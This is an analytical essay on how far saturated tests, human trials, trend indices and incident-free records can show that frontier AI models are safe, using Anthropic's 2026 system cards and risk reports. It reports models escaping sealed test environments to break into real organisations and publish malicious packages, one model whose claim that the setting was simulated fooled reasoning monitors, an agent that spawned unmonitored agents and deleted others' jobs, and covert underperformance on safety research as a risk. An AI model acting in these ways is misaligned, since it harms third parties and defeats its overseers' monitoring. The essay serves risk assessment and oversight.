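The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with different safeguards) contains an unusually clear response to a saturated test. Anthropic's regulatory framework has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the second tier if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight, build trust with its targets, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

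Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of the model by telling it to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, with obstacles such as account bans. In one scenario it tried to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it tried to inflame social divisions. Its median scores at the highest difficulty were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range Anthropic associates with the second tier. Mythos 5 had scored 24 and 23.5.

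Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive". The scores were near the ceiling, and Claude simulated the people the model was trying to persuade. The test could show that the model can sustain a campaign, but not that a real person would come to trust it or still hold the new belief a month later. The likelihood ratio is therefore near one, and "inconclusive" is the right word. It also leaves the question open for the developer to investigate, whereas "not crossed" would have closed it. Anthropic said it was strengthening its safeguards and building a more realistic test.

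Anthropic's other verdicts in the same document don't all take this form.

| Danger | Test results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Influence campaigns | Near the ceiling, with simulated targets | Inconclusive |
| Known weapons | Above the warning mark on three of four automated tests | May have crossed, and treated as if it had |
| Novel weapons | Above a warning mark on both automated tests, but experts found serious weaknesses | Not crossed |
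| Automated AI research | Old tests saturated and no longer run, but below the required score on a newer one | Not crossed |

The conclusion about known weapons follows the same rule as the one about influence campaigns. On a test of practical virology questions with images, for example, the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Scores that high can no longer rule out the risk from known weapons, and Anthropic didn't claim that they did.

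Anthropic described its two automated tests for novel weapons as necessary but insufficient indicators. Fifty-seven people from the top of the American job market in the field had also taken the RNA test, and the model's average prediction score was higher than that of 90 per cent of them. In the other test, the model had to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and it outperformed a specialised protein model using only its own knowledge. If both tests measure necessary skills, failing either would have ruled out the danger, but passing both does not show whether the danger exists.

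Anthropic still reached a negative verdict because it had a second kind of evidence, from tests that weren't saturated. A more dangerous model could have done better on them. Experts who worked with the model found that, besides lacking new ideas, it went along with weak questions and missed how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic science fellows, red-teaming for the first time, also tried to design an agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed a lot to the designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. These results are a sound reason to treat novel weapons differently from influence campaigns, for which Anthropic had no results with real people.

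Still, the verdict depends on how reliably the expert testing would detect a dangerous model. Anthropic itself calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "challenging and error-prone", even for experienced researchers. In the exercise on crop disease, where generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. If a dangerous model would have looked this weak half the time, the expert results would only roughly halve the probability of danger, as in the middle row of the worked example.

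Automated research raises two questions, one about replacing Anthropic's researchers and one about speeding up their work. For replacement, Anthropic again has a test that can rule out the capability. CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. However, the test may not have elicited the model's full ability. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, possibly because it cut its investigations short, even though staff found it somewhat more useful. Anthropic didn't think this problem affected the score much.

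A low score on CoBench doesn't show that the model can't speed up research. Anthropic had fewer ways to test for this ability, and much of its evidence came from trend measures.

### Harder tasks

A saturated test can be replaced with a harder one. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. The top end of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central figure. But METR said the newest models still failed relatively few of the tasks.

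Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and METR had done so for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the variation between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Time horizons are therefore better for following progress than for showing that a model is below a particular threshold.

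In November 2026, METR published results on new tasks, including much longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

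Many of the abilities that would matter most for automating research can't be scored against an answer key. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that the METR researchers who judged the designs found none of them useful. But METR rated the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

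These failures give some support for ruling out full automation, because a research team that can't design a useful experiment can't run a laboratory. METR used similar reasoning before the release of Mythos 5.1. It found the model markedly better than its predecessors at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with constant feedback, but below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) found the next model substantially better at checkable tasks and still thought full automation unlikely, but was uncertain. Such conclusions may not hold for long if a failing result has become borderline within a year.

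Results on harder tasks are also weaker evidence about misuse than about whether a model can replace workers. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is the right sort of figure for an employer, but an attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds at a task 10 per cent of the time, someone who makes ten independent attempts, and can tell which ones worked, has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

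### Trials with people

A trial with people can address the poor match between test and harm, because it measures whether someone with the model does better than someone without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

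The trial's sensitivity was too low for this result to be very reassuring. On a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to 13.2, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 30 per cent of the time. In the worked example, a clean result from a test with that sensitivity lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 7.6. The researchers also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a tenfold improvement on such tasks implausible, but not a doubling.

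The results of such trials can also be out of date by the time they are published. The participants worked in the summer of 2025 with the models of that period, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared in 2026. Anthropic's quicker exercises with experts avoid this delay, but they involve small groups and no comparison with people working without the model.

### Trend indices

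An index that combines many tests is harder to saturate, because developers can keep adding harder tests to it. It can also show a change in the rate of progress that no single test would show. Anthropic used its index this way in September, when Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, against 160.73 for Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. Anthropic inferred that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump that raised the whole trend line, and that progress had since continued at the earlier rate. But the confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.2 to 169, which includes the scores of all three models, so the index couldn't reliably rank them. Three scores this close together are also weak evidence about the rate of progress.

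The index also depends on which tests and models go into it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have trained their models hardest. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. A rising index therefore doesn't show a general acceleration, and progress in a skill the index doesn't cover could accelerate while the index stays steady.

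Two months later, METR reached a different view of the pace after spending months examining internal data at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a one-time jump was a reasonable interpretation of the public models, but is no longer tenable when the models Anthropic had kept internal are included. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI.

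In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a personal opinion that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The two assessments may not contradict each other outright. In September, Anthropic denied a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of only 1.6. Cotra reads the policy as requiring a doubling that is plausibly due to AI, which is an easier threshold to meet. The evidence also allows for disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic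 in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

The September trend was poor evidence against acceleration. Anthropic had admitted that its indicators lagged and would have difficulty showing a very recent change. An index of released models would also have looked much the same if progress was fastest in Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic called the influence-campaign result inconclusive because the test could no longer distinguish between the possibilities, and the September trend was also inconclusive for that reason.

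## What an incident-free record can show

When tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, developers and reviewers often turn to its record in use. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic counted experience with earlier models as evidence that its current ones are unlikely to be badly misaligned, and METR said the public record of Opus 4.6 had helped persuade it. If people have used a system millions of times without causing a catastrophe, catastrophes can't be very common. But safety engineers and statisticians worked out long ago how much a clean record proves, and it is usually much less than people expect.

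### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

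Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If 300 patients take a new drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. At any higher rate, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. To lower that limit to 1 in a million, researchers would need about three million patients without a serious reaction.

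The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger, so its record alone was consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in eight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. To support their figure from the flight record alone, the managers would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in the loss of the shuttle.

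AI models build up a record much faster, because many copies run at once. According to The Next Web, some 50,000 of Anthropic's contractors had about 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months. If none of those exchanges led to a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a rate of no more than about 1 in 44 million. At that rate, the next 133 million exchanges would produce three catastrophes on average. Heavy use without a catastrophe therefore lowers the bound on the risk per exchange, but not the bound on how many catastrophes to expect from the same amount of use again.

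Safety targets usually concern total risk. If each year counts as one trial, a developer would need 30 million incident-free years to show from the record that its system meets Buhl and colleagues' limit of a one in ten million chance of mass deaths per year.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what to expect of a program that has run for a time t without failing.

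If the program fails at a constant but unknown rate r, its chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−rt). An assessor who knows nothing about r might start by treating every value as equally likely. After the program has run for a time t without failing, high values of r are much less likely than low ones. Averaging over the values of r, weighted by their updated probabilities, gives a chance of t/(t + s) that the program will run for a further time s without failing. The chance that it will run for as long again is therefore one half. To be 99 per cent sure of one more month without failure, this assessor would need a record of 99 such months, or more than eight years.

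Taken literally, the formula gives an even chance of a catastrophe next year after a single year without one. Hardly anyone believes this about today's AI models, and rightly so, because people don't start from ignorance. They know, for example, that making a biological weapon is difficult and that few people want to. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software, arguing that anyone who is very confident in a system after a modest period without failures must have been very confident at the start. A developer that rates a risk as "very low" therefore has to get most of that confidence from what it knows about the model and its safeguards, rather than from the record.

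An aircraft's most critical systems usually have to meet a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for a way to avoid such long tests.

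Engineers can try to reduce testing by running several separately written programs side by side, so that the system fails only if they all do. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. But Butler and Finelli argued that demonstrating that much independence would take at least as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid. Experiments had also found that programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

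### Three assumptions that AI strains

These calculations assume that past trials resemble future use, that the system stays the same, and that someone would notice a failure, all of which are doubtful for AI.

The only conversations that test whether a model can help make a weapon are serious attempts by people who want one, and there may have been very few. If ten groups have tried and failed, the record is compatible with a success rate of about one in four, however many millions of other people have used the model for tasks like spreadsheets. The attempts also aren't independent, since an attacker who finds a way past the safeguards can share it with others.

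A model's use also grows and changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by April the company's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional methods of access control and monitoring. Littlewood and Strigini's formula applies to the number of uses as well as to time. If a model is used nine times as much in the next few months as it has been so far, the assessor who starts from ignorance should give it only a 10 per cent chance of remaining free of incidents over that period.

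The system itself rarely stays the same for long. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April. Mythos 5 followed by June, Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A developer that starts a new record with each model will never have a long one. If it also counts the old model's record, it has to assume that the new model is at least as safe as the old one, which is much of what it wanted to show with the record. Changes to safeguards also change the system, as when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters in August for users asking about biology.

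Some harms take a long time to appear. People who breathe asbestos fibres usually fall ill decades later, so a factory's first ten years without a case are very little evidence that it is safe. A model that planted a weakness in some code, or corrupted its successor's training data, might do no visible damage for months or years. Other harms may go unseen because somebody hides them. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five cases in which users got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their biological research.

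The rule of three can be adjusted for unnoticed failures. If people notice only a fraction d of failures, a record with none in n trials gives an upper bound of about 3/(nd). If they notice one failure in ten, the bound is ten times the usual 3/n. The bound can't be calculated without knowing d. Two failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 give some idea of how low d can be, even at a company that is looking for problems.

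### Internet access that nobody noticed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the review found, the earliest in April, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems.

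In the tests, each model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review. Two of the three victims had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

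Someone who applied the rule of three to those 141,006 runs the day before the review began, when no break-ins were known, would have put the rate at no more than about 1 in 47,000 runs. But six of the runs had led to a break-in, a rate of about 1 in 23,500, which is twice that upper bound. Four of the six were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company, which also violates the rule's assumption that runs are independent.

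In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic found a fourth in August, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which had broken into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

The January break-in therefore came before Anthropic's February Risk Report and METR's reviews of it. It happened in a test, did not cause a catastrophe, and does not contradict what METR said about public use. But anyone who counted serious incidents involving Opus 4.6 that spring would have got the wrong count.

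Anthropic missed the incidents partly because, by its own account, its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and it had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Better coverage would not have caught everything. When Anthropic tried newer monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that review a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most worrying of the four. The model had justified its attack by writing repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to treat the attack as causing no real harm.

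Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is much better evidence than the earlier absence of reports, because Anthropic had looked for incidents and could check the search against known ones. But four incidents are a weak test, since a search that misses a quarter of all incidents would still find all four about 32 per cent of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they are a poor guide to how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

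Anthropic's August Risk Report argued that its monitoring would probably reveal dangerous behaviour by its models. In reply, Zvi Mowshowitz asked, "So, are you sure you would notice?" and pointed to the months of unnoticed internet access.

### Eleven months without biology filters

The second failure involved the filters that block dangerous biological exchanges, on which Anthropic's rating for known weapons depends. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, but according to The Next Web's account of the August report, they did not run until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and provide feedback for training. The 133 million exchanges mentioned above took place on those platforms without the filters. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries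 about.

A software flag intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. Butler and Finelli's warning about independence applies here, because the filter and the log appeared to be two separate layers of protection but could both be disabled by a single setting.

Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the gap was open and had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. In August it retroactively changed the February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). This correction is separate from the rise in the alignment rating.

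Anthropic made the correction even though it had found no clear misuse. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from exercises in which people attack a model to test it. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It was more worried about the "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

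Anthropic was right to change the rating, because the clean record had never been good evidence that the filters worked. Suppose one person in 100,000 would seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon. A group of 50,000 would then have about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such person, so the record would probably have been clean even without filters. Anthropic's February rating of "very low" had relied on the belief that its filters covered all the traffic that mattered, which turned out to be false.

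The later review can also miss harmful requests that are disguised. Sonnet 5 flagged hundreds of deliberate test attacks, so it can recognise many harmful requests, but a real attacker has more reason to disguise them, as the users in McPhillips's report did.

Anthropic often learned about failures like these by accident. Another company's disclosure prompted the search for internet access. An outside tip in April revealed that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, which gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without biology filters. Mowshowitz quotes a further admission in the August report that filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misaligned behaviour out of the training data had failed for several generations of models "without anyone noticing". Staff discovered this while investigating something else.

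When accidents reveal this many failures, there are probably more that haven't been found. It would still be unfair to conclude that Anthropic has a worse record than its competitors, because a company that never searches its transcripts will have fewer known incidents than one that searches 481 million of them. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rewarding companies for having no known incidents also gives them a reason not to search for any.

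### Events that leave no observers

Human extinction is the one failure that nobody could ever put on record. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom showed how this distorts estimates of risk. (The title refers to anthropic reasoning, the study of how an observer's existence limits what that observer can see, and has nothing to do with the company.)

Imagine 1,000 planets with intelligent life, and a type of disaster that strikes half of them. Nine times out of ten, the disaster leaves no survivors, so observers remain on 50 of the 500 planets it strikes and on all 500 it misses. Observers on only 50 of these 550 planets, or about 9 per cent, will find the disaster in their history, although it struck half of the original 1,000. If the disaster always killed everyone, no observer would find it in their past, however common it was.

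Some argue that survivors can learn something about a risk from having survived it. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still have good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, people might infer from being alive that extinction is unlikely.

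This disagreement matters less for AI than it might seem, because the record so far is weak evidence even on the more optimistic view. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year, a risk almost everyone would consider unacceptable, humanity would still have a 97 per cent chance of surviving three years. Survival would therefore be almost as likely under that risk as under no risk at all, with a likelihood ratio of 0.97. The selection effect also applies only to the very worst outcomes. An event that killed 1,000 people would leave plenty of witnesses, and so would most of the accidents that might precede something worse. Geologists can study asteroid impacts by counting craters on the moon, a record that does not depend on whether anyone on Earth survives. The nearest equivalent for AI is to look for small failures and near misses.

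### Where a clean record is strong evidence

A clean record still counts heavily against a danger that would quickly become public, and METR relied on the record mainly for a danger of that kind. Someone who found that Opus 4.6 could substantially automate a field of research would have had strong reasons to use it, sell the results and tell people about them. Because so many people were using the model, a few months without one credible report was strong evidence that it couldn't do this.

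The table gives made-up figures for three dangers. Each begins with a probability of 10 per cent, and nobody reports a problem in the first few months of use.

| Danger | Chance that someone would have noticed it by then | Probability after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| The model can substantially automate a field of research | 90% | 1.1% |
| The model plants hidden weaknesses in code | 30% | 7.2% |
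| The model subtly underperforms on safety research | 5% | 9.5% |

The same few months without an incident make the first danger about nine times less likely but barely change the likelihood of the last. A developer therefore can't apply a clean record equally to every risk in its report, and has to explain for each one how someone would have found out if it had happened.

One of Anthropic's smaller failures shows the difference between failures that are obvious and failures that only monitoring would catch. As Mowshowitz recounts from the August report, an employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which also ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks. Staff found out because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. The deletions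 would have been hard to miss even without monitoring, but if the agent had copied a file instead, staff might never have known.

Even when a danger is visible, only people who can observe the system can notice it. Anyone could use Opus 4.6, so its public record was good evidence about that model, but it could not show how much Anthropic's unreleased models were speeding up research inside the company.

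A developer can also learn more from a record by planning for it before wide release. It can give the model to a small group for a fixed period, decide in advance which signs of trouble to look for, and plant some incidents to see whether its monitors catch them. Anthropic now does part of this inside the company. At first, it used Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, only in places with better controls. A limited start reduces the damage if the first failure comes early, though it doesn't lengthen a short record. The planted incidents give the developer at least a rough figure for d.

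An incident-free record is weakest as evidence about misaligned models where the other evidence is also weak. METR only "mostly agreed" with Anthropic on three routes to harm, including subtly underperforming on safety research. If a model took any of these routes competently, the record would still be free of incidents, at least for a while.

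## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A developer with weak test results and a short record has to rely more on reasoning, which may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that for very small risks, the chance that the argument is wrong can matter more than the risk estimate itself.

### What a risk estimate leaves out

Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the overall chance has to add the case in which it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

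P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 2 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The first term, for the case where the argument is sound, is 0.98 × 0.00001, or about 0.00001. The second, for the case where it is flawed, is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002. The total is about 1 in 4,800, which is 21 times the argument's own figure. About 95 per cent of that total comes from the second term, so even if the developer refined the original calculation until the first term was zero, the total would fall only to 1 in 5,000.

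The correction matters only when the estimate is very small. If the argument had put the risk at 10 per cent, the same doubt would have lowered the total slightly, to 9.8 per cent.

### How often careful arguments fail

Nobody can measure the chance that a particular argument is flawed, but the rate of errors in published science gives some idea of it. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals in which about 6 papers in 100,000 had been retracted. The study estimated that the rate would be between 0.1 and 1 per cent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher.

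Some errors are slips in calculation. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though they know a mistake could kill someone. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It produced 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics but had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

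Sometimes the background theory is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, and the true age is about 4.5 billion years.

AI developers' risk reports probably contain serious flaws more often than papers in good journals, because fewer independent experts check them and the company has an interest in the result. Two serious flaws in Anthropic's February 2026 report came to light within six months. Its account of the staff survey was inaccurate, and its rating for known weapons relied on biology filters that, as The Next Web reported, were not always running. Neither flaw led to a catastrophe, but a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw looks too low for a report of this kind.

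### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, machines that collide particles at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet stars and planets have survived. One influential analysis put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year.

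That analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument, which had not accounted for the fact that a destroyed Earth would have left no observers. They corrected for this and found that the risk was still low, at less than one in a trillion per year.

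Critics of the Large Hadron Collider worried mostly about black holes. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford event. A number that small is a poor guide to the overall risk, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be far greater.

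Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the collider on the safety report alone. The world then had about 6.5 billion people. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. They concluded that the safety report should not settle the question, not that the collider was dangerous, and they wanted people from outside physics to help estimate the missing numbers.

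### The worst case

Safety engineers have worked out how to put an upper limit on a system's risk without knowing how likely it is to fail if the safety argument is flawed. Suppose an assessor believes that the system's probability of failure is at most y, but thinks there is a probability x that this is wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues showed that the overall probability of failure is then at most x + y − xy. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the assessor is wrong and otherwise fails with probability y, which gives x × 1 + (1 − x) × y = x + y − xy.

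With a doubt of 2 per cent and a y of 1 in 100,000, the worst case is just over 2 per cent, or about 1 in 50, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. To claim an overall risk of 1 in 10,000 with the same y, an assessor would need a doubt below 0.009 per cent. The doubt must always be smaller than the claimed probability, so the lower the claimed risk, the more confident the assessor must be in the argument. To meet Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million per year in this way, a developer would have to be more than 99.99999 per cent sure of its argument.

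The worst case of 1 in 50 is far too pessimistic as an estimate of the risk from AI, because a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make a catastrophe certain. But the earlier example came to 1 in 4,800 only because it assumed that the risk would still be just 1 in 100 if the argument failed. A developer who wants to use the lower number has to defend that assumption.

### Eight claims about misaligned models

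Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report divided the risk from misaligned models into three parts: misalignment that arises by itself and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, misalignment that arises by itself but causes harm in some other way, and misalignment that someone has deliberately put into a model. The report made eight claims about these risks, and the first supports most of the others.

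| Anthropic's claim | What happens if Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose | |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known cases may be worse than they look |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely | Finding no sign of it is much weaker evidence |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low | Finding no sign of it is much weaker evidence |
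| 5. Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitors may miss the attempts |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Monitors may miss the attempts |
| 7. The eight pathways are a sufficient list of threats | Little direct effect |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A model may hide what someone has planted in it |

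Pervasive misalignment appears across a wide range of situations, unlike context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic accepts, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes, that many of the other claims would fail without Claim 1.

For the eight pathways, Anthropic calculates the risk from each type of misalignment by multiplying the probability that it occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that Anthropic fails to mitigate. Anthropic has observed known misalignment, so its occurrence is certain and the low rating must come from the other two factors, which Claims 2 and 5 cover. For context-dependent misalignment, Claim 4 covers the first two factors together and Claim 5 covers the third.

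Anthropic doesn't rate how much harm pervasive misalignment would do and is only moderately confident of mitigating it (Claim 6), so the low risk rating depends almost entirely on Claim 3. Mowshowitz rejects even that moderate confidence, because misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown would already have escaped Anthropic's checks.

Multiplying factors can make a risk look very small, but if several factors depend on the same premise, a mistake about it affects them all. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, the chance of pervasive misalignment is 1 in 1,000 and Anthropic would fail to mitigate it 30 per cent of the time. The chance of unmitigated misalignment is then 0.03 per cent. If Claim 1 is false, Anthropic loses most of its evidence, so suppose the two figures rise to 5 per cent and 90 per cent. The chance is then 4.5 per cent, or 150 times higher. A 5 per cent chance that Claim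 1 is false therefore raises the overall chance of unmitigated misalignment from 0.03 to about 0.25 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but the mixed results of Mythos 5.1 on tests of hidden tasks make the exercise worthwhile.

### From "very low" to "low"

On 24 July, Anthropic still described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. Three weeks later, it raised its overall rating to low. The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which models had broken into real systems or taken other unauthorised actions online, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident, which AISI reported on 4 August.

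Anthropic later explained that it had raised the rating to reflect "increased uncertainty", although it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". Both can be true under the formula, because an argument can still support a very low risk while other evidence makes the argument less likely to be sound. The overall risk then rises even though no step in the argument has changed. In this sense the higher rating was principled, and it was more honest than waiting until Anthropic knew which claim had failed.

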